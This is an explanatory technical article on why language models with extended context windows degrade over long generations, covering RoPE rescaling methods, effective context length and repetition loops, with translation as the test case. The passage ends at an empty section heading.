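# Why language models with extended context windows can break down over long generations, and how evaluations detect it

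## What is a context window, and what does a degraded long generation look like?

A context window is the maximum number of tokens, or small units of text, that a language model can process at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Developers often enlarge the window after a model's original training. The model then accepts far longer documents, but it may still handle them badly. Partway through a long answer, it can start repeating one sentence, produce gibberish, stop too soon, or leave out whole pages. These failures are especially easy to see in long-document translation, because the original determines what the output should contain.

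### How a language model produces text

A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and languages other than English usually need more tokens for the same content. Models also split text differently, so two models with the same window in tokens can hold different amounts of text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) documents this difference across models and kinds of text.

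The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 3,000-word answer in English takes about 4,000 rounds.

For each prediction, a mechanism called attention sets how much every earlier token counts. During translation, most of the weight has to go to the source sentence being translated. Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, point out that a longer input makes this harder because it spreads the weight over more tokens. Attention by itself also ignores word order, so models add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Most recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which developers commonly rescale to enlarge the context window.

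In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often requests paired with good answers. Each answer ends with an end-of-text token, which the model learns to predict like any other. When the model produces that token during generation, the software stops. A translation may end unfinished on page two because the token became likely too early. If the token never becomes likely, the model keeps generating until it hits a limit.

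In training, a language model predicts each next token of a given text, so its own errors never enter its context. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the text reads "The bridge opened in 1911" and the model favours "1912" after the first four words, its score drops slightly, but the next prediction still starts from the correct "1911". Users run models in free-running generation, where "1912" goes into the text and every later prediction builds on it. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and Peng and colleagues list its growing impact among the difficulties of translating whole documents. A good score on a 30,000-token text under teacher forcing is therefore weak evidence that the model can write 30,000 tokens itself.

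### Window, training length and output length

The declared window is the context length that providers advertise. The current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*. Some other models have claimed windows in the millions, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research*. For a model with public weights, the declared window may be only a number in a configuration file. In *Gibberish / Sliding Window*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, two users of a small role-playing model reported getting only gibberish after 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, although its configuration file gave a figure of 32k. One of them suspected a setting that confines attention to a limited stretch of text. This evidence is anecdotal, but the second user saw the same problem in the original, uncompressed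 model, so a faulty conversion is an unlikely cause.

A source text and its translation share the context window. Suppose an English report is 20,000 tokens long and its German translation needs a fifth more, or 24,000. A model with a 32,768-token window can fit the whole report but has only 12,768 tokens left for the translation, which therefore breaks off a little past halfway, regardless of the model's quality. At this ratio, the longest source that fits alongside its full translation is about 14,900 tokens, less than half the window.

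Many providers also cap the output separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. With the same ratio, a single generation could translate a source of about 107,000 tokens, under an eighth of what the model can read. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude models with million-token windows have the same output cap, which also covers the model's preliminary reasoning. The gap can be proportionally wider in older open models. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* that Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes in 131,072 tokens but generates at most 8,192.

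A model's declared context window can be longer than the texts it was trained on. Qwen2, one of the best open models in *RULER* (2024), a set of long-context tests, was trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens and relied on adjustments at the time of use to accept longer ones. Llama 3.1, also among the best, was trained on contexts of 128,000 tokens. Training on long contexts did not guarantee good results, since two models trained on million-token contexts were among the weaker performers, and one of them did worse than the much older Llama 2 7B even on texts of 4,000 tokens.

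The longest output that a model can usefully write depends on different training data. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words. Each wrote at most about 2,000, although such models could read 100,000 tokens. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B separately on three versions of the same data, with answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words removed. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Maximum output length followed the longest answers in the fine-tuning data, even though pre-training had included much longer texts.

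That 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning test that kept only the first 3,000 words of each text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 4,701 words on average and once 8,141. But the output length a model is permitted is still a poor guide to the length it can usefully write. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models for texts of 16,384 and 32,768 words and found that claimed maximum output lengths often differed substantially from what the models managed. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, which Bai's group had trained for long writing, fell 54% short of the smaller target and 78% short of the larger.

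A model's effective context length is the length up to which it still performs a given task to a set standard. *RULER* used the performance of Llama 2 7B, a model with a 4,000-token window, as its standard. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reports that, by this measure, GPT-4 had an effective length of 64,000 tokens and one version of the Chinese model ChatGLM had 4,000, although both had declared windows of 128,000. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concludes from the same tests that the effective length of most models rarely exceeds half the claimed length. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts it at no more than half the *training* length for typical open models, which is a lower figure when the claimed window is longer than the training length.

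These figures describe models from 2024, and windows have grown since. The gap persisted in *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of analytical questions about large document collections, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 at 128,000 tokens and 50.73 at a million. Anthropic warns users of its current models that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. However, effective length is always specific to a task, and most of these tests require only a short answer about a long text. They don't measure how much the same model can write before it goes wrong.

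### What a breakdown looks like

A breakdown here means an output that has stopped doing the task. In this example, the correct translation of a German text is "The bridge opened in 1911. Floods damaged two piers in 1954. The town then closed it to lorries. Engineers replaced the deck in 1987. Today 4,000 people cross it every day." Each sentence stands for several pages. The invented outputs below show the main ways a long translation can fail.

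| Breakdown | Invented output |
|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The bridge opened in 1911. Floods damaged two piers in 1954. Floods damaged… (and so on, up to the token limit) |
| Gibberish, or word salad | The bridge opened in 1911. Floods pier of the whose lorry 19 deck and, and closing seven river the the un |
| Early stop | The bridge opened in 1911. Floods damaged two piers in 1954. |
| Large omission | The bridge opened in 1911. Today 4,000 people cross it every day. |
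| Summary in place of translation | The text describes the history of a bridge from its opening to the present day. |
| Wrong language | The bridge opened in 1911. Hochwasser beschädigte 1954 zwei Pfeiler. Danach sperrte die Stadt sie für Lastwagen. |

Most of these have appeared in published tests, including on tasks other than translation. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models searched long lists for a sequence that met certain conditions. In their written reasoning, some open models narrowed the search to the right place and then repeated the same line again and again. Others copied out large parts of the list word for word, and a few prompt changes did not stop them. Running out of the token budget was the main cause of failure across all models.

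Early stops and omissions are easy to spot when the request prescribes a structure. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts with up to 500 numbered sections. A model asked for 40 might stop after 10, sometimes with a pleasantry such as "I hope these sections are helpful." It might also write the first few sections and then skip to the last. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and many were small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Repeated runs of one request also varied a lot, so one good run doesn't show that a model is reliable. For a 100-section story that called for about 20,000 words, a model from the LongWriter project averaged 6,320 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2,866.

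The example of a summary in place of a translation is also real. Wang and colleagues asked EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model built for European languages, to translate a 4,000-token passage of a Chinese novel into English, and it summarised the passage in English instead. Such a summary can be fluent and accurate in what it includes, so a reader who doesn't see the source might mistake it for a complete translation.

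The categories overlap in practice. A loop that runs to the token limit also leaves the rest of the source untranslated, so the same output contains a repetition and an omission. An output that ends too soon is a breakdown if the model produced its end-of-text token early, but not if the text reached a limit, as in the 32,768-token example. Software can often report which happened. Recent Claude models, for instance, return a specific stop reason when generation reaches the end of the window.

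An ordinary translation error, unlike a breakdown, leaves the surrounding text faithful to the source. The German word *Pfeiler* can mean a pier or a pillar, so a human or machine translator might write "Floods damaged two pillars in 1954." An editor only has to change "pillars" to "piers." Wrong pronouns and clumsy sentences are errors of the same kind. After a breakdown, there is often no sentence left to correct. Some cases are borderline, such as one missing sentence in four hundred, which could be a slip or the first sign of something worse.

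### Why translation makes a good test

Missing or repeated text is easier to detect in a translation than in a novel. Nobody can say beforehand which sentences a novel should contain, or whether a recurring line is a refrain or a fault. In a translation, every passage of the source should have a counterpart, and the length is roughly known. If German versions of English reports usually run a fifth longer, then a 9,000-token translation of a 20,000-token report is almost certainly missing text, and a 60,000-token translation suggests a loop. Checking the length takes no knowledge of German. Single sentences are harder to match because translators merge and split them, which Peng and colleagues count among the complications of scoring whole documents.

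Translation also has established automatic scores. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. chrF compares short runs of characters instead, so a translation gets partial credit when only a word's ending differs. COMET is a neural model, trained on human quality ratings, that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and usually a reference. It accepts at most 512 tokens of each, so it cannot process a long document whole.

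The test is most demanding in single-pass translation, where the model translates the whole document in one generation and must read and write at length at once. Larger windows have made this possible but not dependable. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) still describe it as prone to repetition and to a decline in quality as the text gets longer. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with windows of 32,000 tokens, and their proposed method cuts every document into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens.

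## How is a context window extended, and what can the training leave unlearned?

Developers extend a context window by rescaling the model's position encoding and then, usually, training the model further on long texts. The extra training can be short. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the window of LLaMA, an early Meta model, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with 1,000 training steps. Extended models still make poor use of text far back in the context. Researchers disagree about why, and the cause affects which remedy is worth trying.

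### How RoPE encodes distance

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes two lists of numbers, called the query and the key. The head then computes a score for how much each earlier token should count, by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one.

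RoPE makes the scores depend on distance. It splits a query or key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position m, it turns the arrow of pair i by m·θᵢ radians, where

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d).

Here i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant called the base. Pair 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly.

Suppose that the query's arrow has length |q|, the key's arrow has length |k|, and the angle between them before any turning is φ. With the query at position m and the key at position n, pair i adds

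|q|·|k|·cos(φ + (m − n)·θᵢ)

to the score. The positions enter only through their difference. A query at position 1,000 and a key at position 990 therefore get the same score as an identical query and key at positions 10 and 0.

Pair i completes a full turn every 2π·b^(2i/d) tokens, which is its wavelength. Llama 2 7B has d = 128, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens, so its heads have 64 pairs with very different speeds:

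| Pair | Wavelength in tokens | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Turns within 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 5,215 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 52 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 8,379 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

Pair i never completes a turn in training if 2π·10,000^(i/64) exceeds 4,096, which is true of 18 of the 64 pairs, numbers 46 to 63. A longer text produces no new angles for the fast pairs, because they have already passed through every angle hundreds of times. But the slowest pair turned by at most 27 degrees during training, and it turns by up to 217 degrees in a text of 32,768 tokens.

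### What goes wrong beyond the training length

Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, which has a training length of 2,048 tokens, on books. Its perplexity was 7.2 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, about as bad as an untrained model's.

The model also failed on questions whose answers were nearby, such as a question at position 3,000 with its answer at position 2,900. Training had thoroughly covered distances of 100 tokens. A likely reason for the failure is that softmax divides a fixed total of weight among all earlier tokens. If tokens at unfamiliar distances get absurdly high scores, less weight is left for nearby tokens.

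Chen's group showed that with RoPE, attention scores can become very large beyond the training length. They fitted score curves to random points within that length. The curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 there but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Because the curves did not come from a trained model's queries and keys, they don't show how large the scores get in practice.

The obvious way to extend a context window, fine-tuning the model on longer texts without changing its position encoding, barely worked in one experiment. Researchers hid a five-digit passkey in filler text and measured the greatest distance at which the model recovered it in at least 20% of attempts. After more than 10,000 batches of training on 8,192-token texts, that distance had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

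### Rescaling the rotations

Position interpolation scales the positions in a longer text down to fit the old range. If L is the old context length and L′ the new one, the token at position m gets the rotation previously used for position m·L/L′. To go from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the software divides every position by s = 8, so token 32,000 gets the rotation that token 4,000 used to get. Most positions become fractions, which works because a rotation can be by any angle.

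The model still has to adapt to positions that are closer together. Without further training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16 when Chen's group stretched its window to 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 training steps, both figures were close to 7, and the passkey distance reached the full window, even at 32,768 tokens. Chen's group also calculated that the worst-case limit on the scores is about 600 times smaller for interpolation than for unfamiliar distances, but this ratio is a poor guide to typical errors.

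The drawback is that interpolation crowds positions together. With s = 8, the fastest pair turns by only 7 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) argues that this removes the fine detail a model uses to tell neighbouring tokens apart. It puts the practical limit at about s = 8, beyond which outputs degraded even with fine-tuning. Chen's sixteenfold extension still did well on perplexity and passkey retrieval, though it lost some performance on short tasks.

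Raising the base slows the slowest pairs most and barely changes the fastest ones. Pair 0 doesn't change, because b^0 is 1 for any base. A common formula, known as NTK-aware scaling after a theory of how neural networks learn, sets the new base to b·s^(d/(d−2)). For the Llama 2 example with s = 8, this is about 82,700. The slowest pair then turns at exactly one eighth of its original speed, and the pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts.

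Some of those intermediate amounts are too small. Pair 50 covered 0.49 of a turn in training. The new base slows it by a factor of 5.2, so at 32,768 tokens it reaches 0.75 of a turn and enters angles that training never covered. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule as the most widely adopted one. It chooses the base so that the pair whose wavelength matched the old length gets a wavelength equal to the new length. In the example, this requires a base of about 192,000. Developers often go higher still. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), that model's developers raised its base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 to train it on contexts of 32,000 tokens.

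YaRN treats each pair according to the number of turns, r, that it completes within the old length. For Llama models, Peng and Quesnelle's group leave a pair unchanged if r is above 32 and slow it by the full factor s if r is below 1. In between, they mix the two speeds in proportion to r. In the example, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 slow down eightfold, and 25 fall in between. The three methods slow the pairs by these factors when s = 8:

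| Pair | Position interpolation | Base of 82,700 | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 63 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1·ln s + 1)², which is about 1.46 for s = 8. This scaling makes softmax put more weight on the best matches, which counteracts the spreading of attention over a longer text. The researchers found the formula empirically, by fitting perplexity. With these changes, 400 training steps on segments of 64,000 tokens extended Llama 2's context window sixteenfold.

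Software can also recompute s at every step of generation, as the text grows. Each change of s changes the rotation of every token, but models normally store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The software must therefore store these keys before rotating them. Otherwise, old and new keys follow different scales, and the encoded distances become wrong partway through a long output, even in a well-trained model.

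Slowing the slow pairs by a factor of s keeps them within their old range of angles, yet models often do better with somewhat larger factors. In LongRoPE2, Shang and colleagues suggest that these pairs learned a narrower range than the arithmetic implies. The slowest pair in Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, covers less than 4% of a turn within the training length of 2,048 tokens. The model gets little training at the far end of even that range, because tokens in ordinary documents rarely depend on others 2,000 tokens earlier.

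LongRoPE2 therefore searches for the factors. It uses ten books, each with a short fact inserted at the start and a question about it at the end, and compares candidate factors by the model's perplexity on the answer alone. The search also adjusts the boundary between faster and slower pairs. It tries factors between s and 2s for the slower pairs and applies a base change to the faster ones. In Llama 3 8B, the pairs from 35 upwards never complete a turn in training, but the search moved the boundary down to pair 30. In Phi3-mini, it moved the boundary from 31 to 25. LongRoPE2 then trains each model on 10 billion tokens, using the original rotations for short texts and the new ones for long texts.

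On RULER, with texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 82.0 with LongRoPE2 and 49.4 with YaRN. Moving YaRN's boundary to pair 30, with no other change, raised its score to 71.5, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The same change closed only a quarter of the gap for Phi3-mini. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cautions against extending LongRoPE2's figures to all models, and the difference between these two models supports that warning. The gains from moving the boundary show that some pairs needed more slowing than the standard calculation allows, but they don't prove that too little training was the reason.

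### Distances that training rarely covers

Even in a full-length training text, few pairs of tokens are far apart. In a text of L tokens, L − k pairs are k tokens apart. For L = 4,096, there are 4,095 adjacent pairs but only one pair at distance 4,095. Across all distances, only about a quarter of pairs are more than half the window apart, and about a sixteenth are more than three-quarters apart. Shorter documents reduce these shares further. In the InternLM2 training, half of the data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens and so contributed no pairs that far apart.

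Single-pass translation relies heavily on attention to distant text. When a 14,900-token source and its translation just fit into a 32,768-token window, the model starts translating the first sentence about 14,900 tokens after that sentence appeared, and the gap grows to about 17,900 tokens by the last sentence. The model therefore has to look back across roughly half the window each time it consults the sentence it is translating.

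An and colleagues attribute the gap between training length and effective context length to the scarcity of long distances between tokens in training data. They examined SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 tokens or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. They call this distribution left-skewed because it is concentrated at short distances.

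To test the idea, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on SlimPajama, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. At regular intervals they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and recorded each model's effective length, the greatest length at which it could still find at least two of them. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But the two curves lined up when the researchers plotted effective length against how often that distance had occurred in training. For example, both models reached 1,280 tokens once distance 1,280 had occurred about 100 billion times.

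This evidence is only suggestive, and it comes from two small models. An's group could not directly set how often each distance occurred in training, so they varied the sequence length and the amount of training. Longer sequences also contain more examples where distant text is useful, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those examples from the effect of distance frequency.

STRING, a remedy that needs no training, replaces rare distances with common ones when the model runs. In a text of nine tokens, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. STRING drops 8, 7 and 6 and shifts the rest to the left, which gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. Some distant tokens now have the same distances as the true neighbours, so STRING adds a small constant to all the shifted distances.

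In practice, the shift is a third of the window and the constant is 128. With a window of 120,000 tokens, distances below 40,000 stay the same and larger ones shrink by 39,872, so a token 100,000 positions back is encoded as 60,128 back. This makes some distances ambiguous, since a token 49,872 positions back now has the same encoded distance as one 10,000 back.

Across seven models tested at their full training lengths, the average score for finding the four numbers rose from 67.8 to 85.7. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. The effective length of both models rose from 64,000 to 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B improved by only three points, and its effective length stayed at 32,000 tokens.

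With STRING, Llama 3.1 70B gained an average of 11.6 points on InfiniteBench, a set of more varied long-text tasks. About 70% of that gain came from a single task, looking up values by key in a long list, where its score rose from 2 to 76. Summarization improved by less than one point. STRING clearly helps a model find information, but these results are weak evidence that it would help a model write a long text.

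They also don't establish the cause. STRING removes the rarest distances, but these are also the largest, and RoPE may handle large distances badly however often they occur. An's group also adapted five existing methods to avoid the rare distances, by treating each model's training length as two-thirds of its real value. Those methods averaged between 67.3 and 73.1 on the four-number test, hardly better than the unmodified models. Avoiding the rare distances is evidently not enough, and how a method reassigns them also matters.

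A more direct test changes how much the model learns from long contexts without changing the texts or the positions. Developers often pack several documents into one training window and prevent tokens in one document from attending to another. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, found that with 16,000-token windows, 72.6% of the training signal came from tokens with less than 4,000 tokens of usable context. They gave the remaining tokens extra weight, which raised those tokens' share of the signal from 27.4% to 30.3%.

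That small shift improved the long-context scores of all seven models tested. Llama 3.2 3B gained 17.9 points on RULER at lengths within its training window and 16.1 beyond it. The largest models gained much less, about two points for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Qwen2.5 7B. Too little training with long contexts therefore seems to be a cause, but perhaps a minor one in larger models.

Training on more long texts does not always give better results. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compares two training sets for models that read both images and text. One had many examples close to the maximum of 128,000 tokens, and the other had a natural mix of lengths. The natural mix did slightly better, by up to 1.7 points, although it contained fewer of the longest examples. This suggests that the number of long distances between tokens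 in the training data is not all that matters.

### A base that is too small

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, locate the problem in the rotations themselves. Attention should favour a token that resembles what the query is matching over a random token, however far away it is. They compared a key that is nearly a copy of the query with a random key, on the assumption that the numbers in a query are independent and equally spread. The average advantage of the similar key at distance m is then proportional to

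B(m) = cos(m·θ₀) + cos(m·θ₁) + … + cos(m·θ_(d/2−1)).

At distance zero, every cosine is 1, so the advantage is greatest. As the distance grows, the fast pairs reach scattered angles and their cosines tend to cancel out, so the advantage increasingly depends on the pairs that have hardly turned. If B(m) falls below zero, a random token scores higher on average than the similar one. A larger base gives the head more slow pairs, which keeps B(m) positive over longer distances.

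Men and colleagues calculated the smallest base for which B(m) stays non-negative at every distance up to a given length. It is about 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 tokens, 7.8 million for 128,000 and 510 million for a million. Both bases from the Llama 2 example, 82,700 and 192,000, are too small for 32,768 tokens by this standard, although the larger one keeps every pair within its trained angles.

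They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with a range of bases. Perplexity hardly varied, but the model was much worse at finding a particular sentence among many similar ones when the base was below the calculated minimum. A base of 200,000, almost exactly what the stricter angle rule recommends, gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval.

A base of 500 shows most clearly that training on every angle isn't enough for retrieval. With this base, the slowest pair completes a turn every 2,850 tokens, so training on 4,096 tokens covers every angle that a text of any length can produce. After fine-tuning with this base, Llama 2 kept a low perplexity up to 128,000 tokens, but it couldn't retrieve information from a text of 1,000 tokens, which is shorter than the texts of its original training. The frequency of distances can't explain the differences between bases, because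 the training lengths were the same for every base.

A model can still do well with a base below the calculated minimum. Llama 2 7B has a base of 10,000, well under the 27,000 calculated for its training length, yet it scored 98 out of 100 on An's four-number test at that length. Men's group anticipated such exceptions, because their calculation covers a single layer and a model with many layers can pass information along in stages. The best base may also depend on the task. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) reports that the standard value of 10,000 was not always the best in tests on simple formal languages.

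*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account, in which a larger base only exchanges one weakness for another. With a base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs add what is effectively noise as the distance changes, so a query's attention score can be higher for "France" than for "chair" at one distance and lower at another. The slow pairs are steady but barely change with a shift of one token, so a head that relies on them can't distinguish neighbouring positions.

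The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys has a maximum context length beyond which it must suffer from either reversed preferences or insensitivity to position. The theorem concerns one head in one layer, so it doesn't set a maximum for a whole model, but it does imply that there are limits to what more training on long texts can fix. In their tests on 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed preferences and retrieval tasks from insensitivity to position. The largest accuracy gains they observed from adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without training, were 20 percentage points on Qwen3 8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B.

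### The role of the slow pairs

According to Men's calculation, the slow pairs are essential over long distances, and LongRoPE2 treats them as undertrained. But Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that several models hardly use the rotation of these pairs. They froze the rotation of the slowest pairs and measured perplexity on texts of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, freezing the slowest quarter left perplexity at 2.29. In Llama 2 7B, freezing the slowest tenth raised it only from 2.54 to 2.58, but freezing a quarter raised it above 100. In Phi-3 Small, freezing even a tenth raised it from 2.8 to 46, possibly because the model uses a different pattern of attention.

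Other researchers have found that long-range retrieval depends mostly on the slow pairs. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a model had to retrieve distant information. Removing the slowest dimensions greatly increased the error, while removing the fastest had little effect. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise attributes long-range retrieval to the slow pairs, whose contribution changes smoothly with distance.

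These findings can be reconciled because Oka's group stopped the slow pairs from turning but kept the numbers in them, whereas the retrieval experiment deleted the numbers. A slow pair can be useful for matching content because it hardly turns, so deleting its numbers does a lot of harm even though stopping its rotation does little.

The test texts were also short. Over 4,096 tokens, even the fastest pair in the slowest quarter of Llama 3's pairs turns by only about 12 degrees, so freezing it changes almost nothing. Over 128,000 tokens, that pair would make more than one full turn. The freezing experiment therefore can't show whether slow rotations cause trouble at the lengths that context extension is meant to reach.

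Oka's group also found that each model concentrates its queries and keys in one band of dimension pairs. The band's position depends on the RoPE base and the training length. It forms early in pre-training and barely moves after extension with YaRN or LongRoPE, the predecessor of LongRoPE2. If this finding holds, short fine-tuning mostly preserves the earlier pattern, which might explain why extension can leave weaknesses behind.

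Oka's results are in tension with Men's on the choice of base. A small model with a training length of 512 tokens and a base of 512 had a perplexity of 21 at 1,512 tokens, compared with 44 for a base of 10,000. At 512 tokens, the larger base was slightly better. A small base thus appears to help with texts longer than the training length. But this result measures only perplexity, and Men's model with a base of 500 had low perplexity but failed at retrieval. Settling the question would require running the same retrieval tests on both groups' models at the same lengths.

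### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest evidence separating the effect of unfamiliar angles from that of lack of practice comes from the indexer, a small network in some recent models that selects which earlier tokens the main model may attend to. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) reports that perplexity rose by 1,098% when an indexer trained on 8,000-token texts had to handle 32,000 tokens. Compressing the positions into the trained range, with no further training, reduced the increase to 1.7%. In an early version of the indexer, compressing by a factor of two still left distances of up to 16,000 tokens and cut the increase only from 805% to 565%. Compressing by a factor of four cut it to 0.7%.

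Unfamiliar angles therefore caused nearly all of the collapse. The compressed indexer still picked out only 60% of the tokens it should have selected, compared with 73% for an indexer trained on 32,000-token texts. Lack of practice with long distances could explain this gap, but so could the crowding of positions. An indexer is also much simpler than a language model, where these causes may contribute in different proportions.

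Parts of a model other than RoPE can also take on unfamiliar values. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, studied versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one with no position encoding. By averaging the model's internal activity over many texts, they isolated a component that depends only on position. Beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens, this component took on new values and attention patterns broke down, even in the model without position encoding. Their account implies that a model needs more than correct rotation angles. It is still compatible with the success of position interpolation, because they found that extension methods also bring this component back towards its familiar range.

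*LongReD* (2025) describes skipped positions, a technique that numbers the tokens of a short text as if there were large gaps between its parts. This exposes a model to long distances without long texts, so it can help separate the effects of the two. If a model trained this way did as well on long documents as one trained on real long texts with the same distances, exposure to the rotations would be all that was missing. If it did worse, the model would also need practice finding relevant material among thousands of irrelevant tokens, which a short text can't provide.

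An experiment that varies both the base and the frequency of distances could test An's account against Men's. One could train the same model four times, with a base below or above Men's minimum and with either the natural distribution of distances or a more even one. If frequency is the main problem, the more even distribution should restore retrieval with both bases. If the base sets the limit, the model with the small base should keep failing however often long distances appear in training. Under Wu's account, some heads would also stay unreliable in all four versions until someone changed the balance between their fast and slow pairs.

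Experiments on the slow pairs need to identify them by speed rather than by their position in the software. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that in all four models it covers, the software does not store the dimensions in order of speed, so removing the last block would remove a mixture of fast and slow ones. With the right pairs selected, Oka's freezing test could usefully be repeated at 128,000 tokens. If retrieval improved when the slow pairs stopped turning, their undertrained angles were doing harm, as LongRoPE2 assumes. If nothing changed, the cause would have to be something else.

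## Why does a long generation fall into repetition or gibberish?

A repetition loop sustains itself because a language model's output becomes part of its input. Each repeat raises the probability of the next, until almost none is left for any other token, including the end-of-text token. Gibberish probably has different causes, and there is less evidence about it. Both can occur well within a model's original context window, so a loop in an extended model doesn't show that the extension caused it.

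### How one repeat leads to the next

Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. This is useful because names and phrases recur in ordinary text. But if a model has written "Floods damaged two piers in 1954" and then produces "Floods" again, the heads raise the probability of "damaged", then "two", and so on. After a second copy of the sentence, the context contains two earlier passages with the same continuation. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) lists induction heads and certain neurons among the mechanisms that earlier research has linked to repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that those neurons become more active with each cycle.

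In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even the probability of sentences made of random tokens rose from near zero to near one. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that this effect is stronger for sentences that start with a high probability. A model's own sentences usually have a high probability, especially if the software always picks the most likely token.

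*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar test on models that listen and talk at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often both models tested repeated it.

A loop is hard to leave once each repeated token has a high probability. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.7, random sampling reproduces the whole sentence only 3% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 90% of the time, and at 0.999, 99%. In that last case, all other tokens share the remaining 0.001 probability at each step. They include the end-of-text token, which is especially unlikely because in training it follows finished answers, not the middle of a repeated sentence. The output therefore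 tends to continue until it reaches the token limit.

Duan's group examined the internal workings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. When a loop began, the probability of the top token jumped and the model's uncertainty fell towards zero. Its internal states for the same word in successive cycles became nearly identical. Attention went mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and as repeats filled the recent text, they received a growing share of the attention.

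### What starts a loop

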